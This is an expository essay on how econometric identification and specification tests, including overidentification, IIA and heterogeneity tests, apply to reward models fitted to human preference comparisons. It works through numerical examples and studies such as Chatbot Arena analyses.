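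Suppose human support agents can either answer a customer at once or ask a clarifying question and then give a better-informed answer. Answering at once is worth 1, and agents ask the question 73% of the time. With σ at 1 and no discounting, asking and then answering must be worth 2 in total, but the choices don't show how to divide the 2 between the two steps. Asking may be worth −1 because it annoys people, and the informed answer 3. Or agents may like asking questions, so that asking is worth 2 and the informed answer 0. The formula turns the first reward function into the second when h is 3 in the informed state and 0 elsewhere.

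Now suppose that half the customers leave when an agent asks them something, and that a customer leaving is worth 0. If the informed answer is worth 3, asking is now worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and agents should ask only 38% of the time. If they like asking for its own sake, they will still ask 73% of the time. The two rewards now lead to different behavior because the bonuses cancelled only at the old reply rate.

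Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show how large the ambiguity is in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add to one, so the data contain only n × (k − 1) independent numbers and leave n undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it.

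A standard reward model avoids this ambiguity by treating a whole answer as a single step. The ambiguity returns if the developer uses the model for conversations or tasks in which one answer affects what happens next. The constants for each prompt are then no longer harmless either, because a policy can gain reward by steering users towards prompts with high constants.

### Identification depends on how people compare

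Any proof of identification assumes a rule for how people make choices, including how they make mistakes. Knox and colleagues studied two such rules for annotators who compare short segments of behaviour. Under the usual rule, annotators tend to prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Under the rule they propose, annotators tend to prefer the segment with less regret, meaning that its actions came closer to the best available.

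Ranking segments by their summed reward can give a different result from ranking them by regret. In one segment, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash ranks higher by summed reward, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, but the car that escaped ranks higher by regret.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function that has the right set of best policies, while comparisons based on summed rewards may not. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so no comparison between such segments changes. But the robot now earns a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

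Knox and colleagues also collected human judgments about a simple delivery game, and regret predicted them better than summed rewards did. This supports the regret rule for that game, where people can easily see what the best move would have been. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption will be less accurate where people have less expertise.

### What it costs to remove the ambiguity

Economists deal with these ambiguities by adding information from outside the data. One way is to use an anchor, an action whose reward the analyst claims to know. If we know that asking a question costs support agents 1, their choices imply that an informed answer is worth 3. If we set the reward for asking to 0 because we don't know it, the model fits the original choices just as well but mispredicts what happens when customers start leaving:

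| Assumption | Asking | Informed answer | Share asking, all customers reply | Share asking, half leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking costs 1 (the truth) | −1 | 3 | 73% | 38% |
| Asking is worth nothing | 0 | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| The informed answer is worth nothing | 2 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story to zero. That is reasonable, since someone who stops neither pays nor reads any more. A developer could similarly make scores comparable across prompts by scoring a standard refusal as zero for every prompt, but this anchor would be false because refusing is right for a dangerous request and wrong for a harmless one.

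An anchor can also be an average. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy before moving a reward from one environment to another. Without a choice like this, it isn't clear which of the equivalent rewards to move.

Another remedy is to observe people in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a single constant if the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how heavily people discount the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two environments are enough, and extends it to three. In the support-agent example, when every customer replies, asking plus the informed answer must be worth 2. When half of the customers leave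 and 38% of agents ask, asking plus half the value of the informed answer must be worth 0.5. Solving the two equations gives −1 for asking and 3 for the informed answer.

This method assumes that the agents want the same things in both environments, and that stability is what makes a reward structural. Cao and colleagues also warn that the method is imprecise when the environments differ only slightly. If 5% of customers left instead of half, the share of agents asking would fall only from 73% to 70%. An error of one percentage point in measuring the 70% would then change the estimated value of the informed answer by almost 1, compared with less than 0.1 for the same error when half the customers leave.

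The analyst can also restrict the form of the reward function. Ruling out any effect of tone, for instance, would settle the case of accuracy and confidence, but only by assumption. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known method, can recover a reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state and each action always has the same outcome in a given state. EconIRL, a software project that tests such methods on simulated data, tried it where the true reward also depended on the action. The method failed every check, and tuning could not have helped because the restricted form could not represent the true reward. An analyst who imposes more restrictions than identification requires can test the extra ones against the data.

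### Does it matter if the policy turns out well?

A developer might object that the aim is a good policy, not a correct reward function. Some simulations seem to support this objection. EconIRL's *Simulation Studies* describes how the project generates choices from a known reward, fits various methods to them, and then changes the environment by shifting a payoff, altering where actions lead, or penalising an action. The project then measures how much welfare is lost by acting on the fitted model instead of the true one.

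EconIRL's *Simulation Study* of the IQ-Learn method reports that the method imitated the original behaviour well and passed the checks on welfare after the changes, but failed to recover the rewards or the long-run values of states and actions. EconIRL's *Simulation Study* of another method, GLADIUS, used a correct anchor. The welfare loss was again small and the policy was reasonably accurate, but the level of the rewards was wrong.

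So a reward model can pass a test in a changed environment and still be wrong. In the support-agent example, suppose answering at once becomes worth 1.5 instead of 1. All three rows of the table above then predict that 62% of agents will ask a question, and an experiment would confirm all three. Their predictions differ only when the way customers respond changes.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which responses to a change can be identified from observed choices. Even when choices don't identify the payoffs themselves, they identify how people will respond when a known amount is added to a payoff or when an option disappears. In general, they don't identify how people will respond when actions start to lead to different states or when one group is given another group's preferences. They also don't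 identify the response to a percentage change in a payoff, except under restrictive conditions, because that response depends on the payoff's unknown level.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an example from American farming. Landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model had set some of the switching costs to zero because there was little evidence about them. The team estimated those costs from land resale prices and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a tax on fertiliser. A government could safely have used the original model to predict the effect of a lasting change in crop returns, but its success there would have been no reason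 to trust its predictions about a fertiliser tax.

The objection is therefore right about some uses of a reward model and wrong about others. A developer who trains on single answers can ignore the constants for each prompt. Those constants also don't make it unsafe to subtract a fixed penalty for length, because the penalty changes each reward by a known amount. But the trained policy does depend on whether accuracy or confidence raised the reward, and comparisons in which the two always go together can't settle that. The policy might still turn out well if it never produces confident errors, but another policy trained on the same reward model might produce them often.

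Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that choices can identify how people will behave after a change without identifying how much better or worse off they will be. Similarly, a reward model could correctly predict which of two answers users will choose for every prompt, but a developer still couldn't use it to work out whether users would benefit more from better answers about poetry or about tax.

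## How could an overidentification test catch a wrong reward model?

Suppose an economist estimates the weight travelers put on a minute of travel time, first from bus passengers' choices and then from rail passengers' choices. Either sample is enough to identify the weight, so the other provides a test. If the same weight describes both groups, the two samples estimate the same number. Suppose the estimates are 0.04 and 0.06, each with a standard error of 0.005. They differ by 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.007. Dividing the difference by its standard error and squaring the result gives 8, and a value that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the true weights were equal.

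Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, gave the general form of this test, extending one that J. D. Sargan published in 1958. It uses moment conditions, which state that certain averages are zero when the parameters are correct. For example, the observed share of people who take the bus should on average equal the share the model predicts. With r conditions and q parameters, fitting the model sets q combinations of the conditions to zero. The other r − q combinations should also be close to zero if the model is right, although nothing in the fitting forced them to be. The test statistic is

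J = N × ḡ′Wḡ

N is the number of observations, ḡ is the list of averages at the fitted parameters, and W is a matrix that gives more weight to more precisely measured averages. If the model is right and the sample is large, J follows a chi-square distribution with r − q degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, J then exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. The test is routine in economics, and PyBLP, a software package for estimating demand, has a command for it.

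### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose annotators compare every pair among K answers to a prompt. This gives K(K−1)/2 observed shares, each the fraction of annotators who prefer one answer in a pair to the other. The Bradley–Terry model fits these shares with only K−1 independent reward differences, which leaves (K−1)(K−2)/2 overidentifying restrictions. There are none with two answers, one with three and six with five.

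With three answers, the restriction is that the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is about 1. The gap between A and C should then be about 2, so 88% should prefer A to C. Suppose only 75% do. With 200 judgments per pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model is a compromise that misses all three shares by 5.8 percentage points:

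| Pair | Observed share | Fitted share | Contribution to J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 67.2% | 3.0 |
| B over C | 73% | 67.2% | 3.0 |
| A over C | 75% | 80.8% | 4.3 |

Each contribution is 200 times the squared miss, divided by the fitted share times one minus the fitted share. They add up to a J of about 10, and a value that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. With 20 judgments per pair and the same shares, J is only about 1, which is ordinary. A developer with that many judgments would detect a failure of this size only about one time in six, and would need about 150 per pair to detect it 80% of the time.

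Accuracy would not reveal this failure, because the fitted model ranks every pair correctly and is wrong only about the sizes of the gaps.

### What the developer has to collect

Most preference data can't support this test because, as Liu and colleagues note, a typical sample has only two answers to a prompt. With one pair per prompt, some reward gap will exactly fit any split of preferences between the two answers. The hh-rlhf dataset, an early and influential collection of human judgments, consists of such pairs.

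Such a dataset may still contain restrictions across prompts. A reward model with 4,096 adjustable weights, fitted to 100,000 comparisons, has many more observations than parameters. But those restrictions come from assuming that the same weights apply to every prompt. If they failed, the developer could use a larger network. The failure would not show that the annotators' choices are incompatible with every reward function.

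The test also needs a separate judgment on each pair of answers, not just several answers per prompt. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated feedback, has four answers per prompt, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes separate annotations for several aspects of each answer. If a developer adds up each answer's ratings and prefers the answer with the higher total, the resulting comparisons are always consistent with a ranking, even though people choosing directly between the answers might not have been so consistent.

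A developer could run a version of the test with only one judgment per pair of answers. Suppose three language models, A, B and C, each answer 1,000 prompts, and a different annotator judges each pair of answers. Sometimes the judgments on a prompt will form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. The Bradley–Terry model implies that the two directions are equally likely, whatever the rewards are. For example, if annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time, each direction has a probability of 6.4%. If they prefer A to C only 75% of the time, the probabilities are 13.3% and 5.5%. The developer would then expect about 133 cycles in one direction and 55 in the other, a difference far too large to be chance. This check can miss failures that go in opposite directions on different prompts, because they cancel out.

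### A ranking can be right when the gaps are wrong

The Bradley–Terry formula is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a ranking. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if at least half of people prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C, then at least half prefer A to C. The example above easily satisfies this weaker condition.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. A group can produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, as if the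 annotators were indifferent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives a similar explanation for cycles in language models' own choices, which can come from a mixture of orderings that are each coherent.

Researchers usually test transitivity as the null hypothesis. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to reject it may only mean there is too little data. Toyoda instead makes a violation of transitivity the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence for transitivity. The statistic measures how badly the data fit the closest set of probabilities that violates transitivity, and the threshold for rejection at the 5% level is 4.23.

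For the example with shares of 73%, 73% and 75%, Toyoda's formula gives about 52 with 200 judgments per pair and 5.2 with 20. So even 20 judgments per pair are enough to support a ranking, but they can't show that the Bradley–Terry gaps are wrong. A developer who only needs to know which answer most people prefer could stop at 20, while one who will train a policy on the gaps would need more.

### Tests on AI preference data

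Published tests of this kind on AI preference data seem scarce, and the clearest ones compare whole language models rather than answers to a single prompt. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on 1.49 million votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 129 language models. They split the votes into two halves and used one half to construct extra predictors for the other. If the votes depend only on each language model's score, the extra predictors should not help. They did help, and the test rejected the Bradley–Terry model with a p-value of 0.001.

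The evidence is a little weaker than that number suggests, because Tang and colleagues built new predictors after the ones they used for chess, tennis and other games did not lead to a rejection on the Arena data. If they tried only two sets, doubling the p-value to 0.002 would allow for the second attempt, and that is still strong evidence.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) reports another test on votes from the same site. If the tested model were correct, one would expect 5% of resampled datasets to exceed the rejection threshold. About 10% did so for small sets of language models, and about 60% for sets of 21.

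Neither result shows that a reward model for answers to a given prompt must be wrong. Suppose one language model is better at code and another at poetry. Averaging votes over prompts can produce vote shares that violate the Bradley–Terry formula, even if the formula holds exactly for each prompt.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models' own preferences among films, but its design would also suit answers to a prompt. The researchers count the cycles among sets of three films and compare the number with two simulations, one in which every choice is a coin toss and one in which choices follow the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The second simulation is needed because random variation produces some cycles even when the Bradley–Terry model is right.

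### Ratings and comparisons as two measurements of one reward

A developer can also get restrictions by collecting two kinds of feedback. If annotators both rate answers on a scale and compare them, the two sets of judgments should reflect the same rewards. The developer needs one pair of answers to estimate how much reward a rating point represents, so a second pair provides the first restriction to test. Suppose annotators rate one program a point above another and one poem a point above another, while their comparisons imply reward gaps of 2 for the programs and 1 for the poems. The restriction fails because a rating point would have to represent twice as much reward for the programs as for the poems. Perhaps annotators compare poems less consistently than programs, or use different standards when they rate and when they compare.

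In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) measured this kind of disagreement. They had a language model write five answers to each prompt, then collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons. With ties counted as a verdict, the ratings and comparisons agreed on 41% of the 500 pairs judged by people. Chance agreement, given the same proportions of wins and ties, would be 33%. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases.

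Noise could explain much of this disagreement. Two independent judgments that each favour the better answer 73% of the time will disagree in 39% of cases, even though both reflect the same reward. An overidentification test would instead check whether the average rewards implied by the two methods differ by more than sampling error allows.

Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues comes closer to that. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People judged the selected answers against those of a reference model on 553 new prompts. When people made comparisons, selecting with the ratings model raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points, and selecting with the comparisons model raised it by 11.2. When they gave ratings, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points. Which reward model looked better therefore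 depended on whether people compared or rated the answers. However, the 0.7-point difference under ratings is well within sampling error, and the 5.9-point difference under comparisons is only about twice its standard error if we treat the two win rates as independent. I read this as suggestive evidence of a systematic difference.

The annotators' explanations suggest how comparisons and ratings could disagree. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

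Demonstrations, which are answers that people write themselves, could provide another measurement. Under a random utility model, people should more often write the kinds of answer they value more. But someone may prefer a sonnet and not be able to write one, so a conflict between demonstrations and comparisons might result from a lack of skill rather than a wrong reward model.

### Revealed-preference tests

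Economists can also test whether choices are consistent with some utility function, without assuming a formula for it or a distribution for the random part. Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian developed the best-known tests, which apply to people who buy goods at changing prices.

Suppose someone has $10 to spend each week. In the first week apples cost $1 and loaves of bread $2, and the person buys two apples and four loaves. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the person buys four apples and two loaves. Each week, the person could have bought the other week's basket for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on more food. No stable utility function can explain both choices if more food is always better.

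The equivalent for one annotator is a cycle among three answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the model of choice has no random part, a single cycle rules out every reward function for that annotator, even if the cycle came from a moment's inattention. Allen and Rehbeck (2020) explain in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* that the usual method can no longer produce coherent predictions if the data violate the model even slightly. Testing for inattention requires repeating questions to the same person, which also provides evidence on whether recorded choices match intentions.

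### What can go wrong with the test

A model can be too flexible to test. In *Overidentification in Regular Models*, Chen and Santos (2018) extend the idea of leftover conditions to models whose parameters can't simply be counted, including models with unknown functions. By their criterion, a model is too flexible if it could accommodate every small change in the distribution of the data. A test at the 5% level will then detect small departures from the model no more than 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random.

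Chen and Santos also prove that a useful test exists exactly when the model's assumptions make it possible to estimate something more precisely. In the three-answer example, with 200 judgments per pair and shares that satisfy the Bradley–Terry model, a developer can estimate the gap between A and C directly, with a standard error of 0.22. The sum of the other two gaps gives a second estimate, with a standard error of 0.23. Combining the two estimates reduces the standard error to 0.16, and comparing them tests the model. If annotators compared only A with C, the developer would have no second estimate to combine or compare with the first. Much the same is true of a very flexible reward network fitted to one pair per prompt.

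Even when restrictions exist, the test may have little power. Bowsher (2000), in *On Testing Overidentifying Restrictions in Dynamic Panel Data Models*, found that the Sargan–Hansen test had no power in simulated datasets of the sizes economists often use. Testing fewer conditions helped, and it also helps with preference data. Nine answers to a prompt leave 28 restrictions. Suppose one of them fails badly enough that a test of it alone would detect the failure 89% of the time. If the other 27 hold, a joint test of all 28 will detect it only about 35% of the time. A developer who suspects that length distorts the comparisons should therefore choose in advance a few sets of answers that differ in length and test only those sets.

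A wrong reward model can also pass the test if its errors satisfy the restrictions. Suppose response A is 100 words longer than B, B is 100 words longer than C, and hurried annotators score responses by length, at one point per 100 words. They will choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The test checks only whether the comparisons are consistent with one another, so it cannot detect a length bias that affects all three in this way. It also cannot determine whether annotators rewarded accuracy or confidence when the two always occur together.

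*A Misuse of Specification Tests* (2022) proves a more general result about small departures from a model. One component of the departure determines the bias of an efficient estimator, and a separate component determines the power of the test. For example, the model can fit the hurried annotators' taste for length exactly by changing the estimated rewards, so J stays small however much they care about length.

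No model is exactly right, so with enough data the test has the opposite problem and rejects models for very small errors. Suppose the true share preferring A to C is 87% instead of the 88% the model implies. Few developers would care about the difference, but with 25,000 judgments per pair, J would be about 10, the same as in the example where the model was wrong by 13 points.

In Chatbot Arena, the failure of the Bradley–Terry model probably matters little for predicting votes. Tang and colleagues compared how well different rating systems predicted the next vote, using the same loss as in fitting a reward model. Elo, which gives each language model one score, had an average loss of 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 for a more flexible system that allows cycles and 0.6619 for one that estimates every pair separately. The flexible systems had plenty of data to learn from, with more than 23,000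 votes per language model on average. On data from the card game Hearthstone, however, the system that allows cycles predicted better than Elo, with a loss of 0.6847 against 0.6898.

### What to do after a rejection

A developer should first look at the size of the misses, because a miss of 5.8 points on every pair could matter a great deal in training, while a miss of half a point probably would not. It also helps to see where the misses occur. If they are concentrated in one kind of prompt or one group of annotators, the developer can model that kind or group separately. J alone doesn't show which assumption is wrong, so the developer needs more specific tests to find out.

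Ignoring a large failure is risky because the fitted rewards then depend on which pairs the annotators happened to compare. In the three-answer example, the fitted gap between A and C is about 1.1 if almost all the judgments compare those two, and about 2 if almost none do. Suppose the starting model gives A and C equally often, and the penalty for moving away from that model has weight τ = 0.5. The trained policy will then favour A over C at odds of 9 to 1 in the first case and 53 to 1 in the second, although people's preferences are the same in both. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns that, when the data are choices between two options, even a balanced design doesn't guarantee that a misspecified Bradley–Terry model will recover the underlying scores.

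The alternative proposed there separates each option's overall strength from a cyclic part. In the example, a model of this kind gives gaps of 0.7 between A and B and between B and C, plus a cyclic term of 0.3. These three numbers reproduce the three shares exactly, but a model with three free numbers can fit any three shares. Without further restrictions, the richer model therefore cannot fail the test, and the developer needs new data to check it.

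*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tests another model that allows cycles. The researchers constructed comparisons from UltraFeedback so that three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The model first learned which answer was dominant, reaching about 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle, reaching nearly 100%. This shows that such a model can learn cycles, but not how common they are in human judgments, because the researchers constructed these cycles themselves.

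A developer can also keep the simpler model and allow for its error. Allen and Rehbeck calculate the smallest error, in dollars, that would reconcile a person's purchases with a utility function. In the example of apples and bread, it is $2, which is how much the person overspent each week if the two baskets are equally good. Allen and Rehbeck then assume that the error will be no larger at new prices and calculate which purchases are compatible with it. In their petrol data, estimated demand did not always fall as the price rose, so the exact model failed. The error needed to explain the data was small, and the bounds on people's gains and losses from price changes were narrow. The bounds on how much petrol people would buy were sometimes much less informative, depending on how the data had been smoothed.

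The same idea could work for a reward model. In the three-answer example, the best fit misses each share by 5.8 percentage points. If it predicts that 60% of annotators will prefer a new answer D to A, the developer could plan for a share from 54% to 66%. If it predicts 55%, the range extends below 50%, and the developer can't be sure which answer most annotators would prefer.

Allen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their assumption is questionable when the new conditions differ greatly from the old ones. Training a policy hard on a reward model can create such conditions. An error of 5.8 points on answers like A, B and C does not limit how large the error could be on answers that annotators have never compared.

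## Which specification tests apply to a reward model's assumptions about choice?

Specification tests can check each of the three assumptions behind McFadden's derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula separately: the unseen parts of utility are independent across options, everyone shares the same v, and the unseen parts follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes the curve logistic.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

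Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so we expect 50% to drive and 25% to take each bus. The logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of options, predicts a third for each. It makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(v), so the odds between the car and the red bus depend only on those two options. This property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), fails here because anyone who likes the red bus also likes the blue one, so the unobserved parts of the two buses' utilities are not independent.

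Near-identical answers can cause the same problem in a reward model. Suppose annotators pick the best of three answers: a direct one, a cautious one and a paraphrase of the cautious one. Half of them want directness and half want caution, so the direct answer gets 50% of the choices and the others get 25% each. A logit model fitted to these choices scores the direct answer 0.69 above the cautious one, although the two would tie in a head-to-head comparison. If the starting model gives the direct and cautious answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained policy will favour the direct one at odds of about 1,000 to 1.

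Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed what became the best-known test of IIA, and the journal *Econometrica* published their article in 1984. The analyst fits the model to all the choices, then drops one option along with everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by sampling error. The statistic is

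T = (θ_A − θ_C)′ [V_A − V_C]⁻¹ (θ_A − θ_C)

θ_C and θ_A are the estimates of the same parameters from the complete and reduced sets of options, and V_C and V_A are their covariance matrices. The formula subtracts the matrices because, when the model is right, the complete data give the most precise estimates possible, so the variance of the difference between the estimates equals the difference between their variances. In large samples, T follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter compared.

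Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the weight on running costs nearly tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036, while the weight on the purchase price stayed at −0.016. The rate at which buyers appeared to discount future costs therefore fell from about 120% a year to about 40%. T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, and a value that large would occur by chance about once in 500 times. Hausman and McFadden warned that a rejection can also mean that the model uses the wrong explanatory variables.

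### How well the IIA test works

The Hausman–McFadden test can reject a true logit model too often, even in samples that seem large. Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, simulated choices among four options from a true logit model, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected the model 5% of the time. The Hausman–McFadden test rejected it 15% of the time with 400 or 1,000 choices, and 8% of the time with 10,000.

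The Hausman-McFadden statistic can come out negative, which a chi-square variable never does. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) attributes this to an improper variance matrix and reports that a corrected one brings the small-sample distribution close to chi-square. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, ran simulations of the three most discussed IIA tests and concluded that tests which refit the model to a reduced set of options are "unsatisfactory for applied work". The statistics site Statistical Horizons quotes this conclusion with approval.

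Fok and Paap propose an overidentification test as an alternative. Under IIA, among people who chose either of two given options, the choice between those two should follow a two-option logit model. The pairs together supply more conditions than there are parameters. In simulations, this test rejected the true model 4 or 5% of the time at every sample size. When the options came in similar pairs, like the two buses, it detected the violation of IIA 80% of the time with 1,000 choices, compared with 25% for the Hausman–McFadden test after adjusting for that test's excess false alarms.

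Neither test works with ordinary preference data, because dropping one of two answers leaves no choice to explain. Even three-way choices may not be enough. In the commuting example, a logit model perfectly fits shares of 50% for the car and 25% for each bus if the car's utility is 0.69 higher than each bus's. Statistical Horizons explains that IIA can't be tested when a model is flexible enough to reproduce every share. Nor can it be tested for a reward model that can give each answer to a prompt any score.

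Economists often must work with the options people happened to face, but a developer can choose what annotators see. Suppose 200 annotators choose between the direct and the cautious answer and split evenly. Another 200 also see the paraphrase, and they choose the direct answer 100 times and each of the others 50 times. The estimated gap between the direct and the cautious answer is 0 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. The variances of these estimates are 0.02 and 0.03, which sum to 0.05 because the groups are separate. Dividing the squared difference between the estimates by 0.05 gives 9.6, which is strong evidence against IIA from 400 judgments.

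### What pairs cannot show about similar answers

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise data can't reveal which answers appeal to the same people. In their probit model, the utilities of all the options follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each option and a covariance for each pair. For any such model with at least three options, infinitely many others give the same probability for every pairwise choice. In the example, every pair of the three answers ties, just as it would if the answers were unrelated and equally popular. Only a three-way choice distinguishes the two cases, with shares of 50%, 25% and 25% in the example and a third each if the answers were unrelated.

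Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that, once the analyst fixes the overall level and scale of utility, three-way choices determine every average and covariance, however many options there are. But every pair of options has to appear together often enough, so the number of judgments needed grows with the square of the number of options.

In one simulation, all options were equally popular on average but people's tastes were strongly correlated. Each model was given a person's ranking of four options and predicted that person's choice between two others. The logit model and the probit model fitted to two-way choices were right half the time, no better than guessing. The probit model fitted to three-way choices was right 79% of the time.

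The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, the correlated model raised accuracy from logit's 66% to 68%, and on films and jokes it made almost no difference. None of the data concerned AI answers. Allowing for correlation also changed which two kinds of sushi to put on a menu. The logit menu paired fatty tuna with ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The correlated model's menu replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate. A developer deciding which two drafts to offer users has a similar problem.

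Correlation can also distort a reward model that only ever gives one answer. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer an answer to a copy of it with a typo, and 73% prefer the same answer to one that takes a different approach. The Bradley–Terry model infers reward gaps of 4.6 and 1, as if the typo mattered more than four times as much as the approach. But the typo may matter very little and still decide the choice, because the two copies are otherwise identical. Pairwise data alone can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one between very similar answers.

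### One utility for everyone

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, as if all annotators had the same utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this assumption can lead to badly wrong results. Suppose 70% of people value an answer at +1, 30% value it at −3, and everyone values an alternative at 0. The answer's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so people would be better off on average with the alternative.

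Now suppose each person chooses according to the logistic formula. Those who like the answer choose it 73.1% of the time, and those who dislike it choose it 4.7% of the time. The overall share is

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

A Bradley–Terry model turns this share into a reward of about +0.1, which has the wrong sign because the average utility is −0.2. If τ is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained policy will give the disliked answer about 74% of the time. With the average utility as the reward, it would give that answer about 12% of the time.

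The error has no upper limit. If the minority valued the answer at −100, the average would be −29.3, but the overall share choosing it would fall only to 51.2%, and the fitted reward would still be positive. Someone who already rejects an answer 95% of the time can only raise that rate to 100%, however much they dislike it. Aouad and colleagues prove a related result for reward functions that are weighted sums of normally distributed features. The fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights, in which people with the most predictable choices count least.

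### Testing whether people differ

Economists can look for differences between people even when each person chooses only once. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* builds on a test that Halbert White published in 1982. White's test compares two measures of how much information the data contain, which should agree if the model is right. In 1984, Andrew Chesher reinterpreted it as a test for unobserved differences between people.

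With two answers and one feature, such as caution, the test comes down to checking whether the following quantity averages about zero:

(y − p) × (1 − 2p) × x²

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted chance of that choice, and x is how much more cautious the first answer is. If some annotators like caution and others dislike it, pairs that differ greatly in caution will split more evenly than the model predicts, and the average will be positive. But on a single pair of answers, p equals the observed share of annotators who chose the first answer, so the average is exactly zero no matter how much annotators differ. The average can also be positive because annotators sometimes choose carelessly.

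Repeated judgments by the same person give more direct evidence, if the dataset records who made each one. If everyone had the same utility and chose the answer in the last example 52.6% of the time, two independent judgments by the same person would agree 50% of the time. With the 70/30 split, they would agree 70% of the time. A hundred annotators judging twice would be enough to distinguish the two cases, since the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Annotators might remember their first choice, so it would be safer to use two prompts that offer the same trade-off.

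Such a test can show that people differ, but it is a poor measure of how much the minority minds. People who value an answer at −10 and people who value it at −100 both reject it almost every time. A developer would need other evidence, such as ratings or what people would give up to avoid the answer.

A model that allows for different tastes makes new assumptions, which also need testing. *Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2020) extends the Hausman–McFadden test to mixed logit, the standard economic model in which tastes vary from person to person according to some distribution.

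### Reward models that allow for differences

Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss used in fitting. The usual loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each choice. The sign estimator instead counts the comparisons the model ranks wrongly, using a smooth approximation because a raw count is hard to minimise. They prove that the estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In that case, most people choose an answer exactly when its average utility is higher.

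The sign estimator doesn't fix the 70/30 example, where the spread is lopsided. There, 52.6% of choices favour the answer with the lower average utility, so a method that follows the majority will also rank the answers wrongly. The estimator recovers only a ranking, or the relative weights on features if the reward is a weighted sum, so the developer still has to set the scale of the rewards before training a policy.

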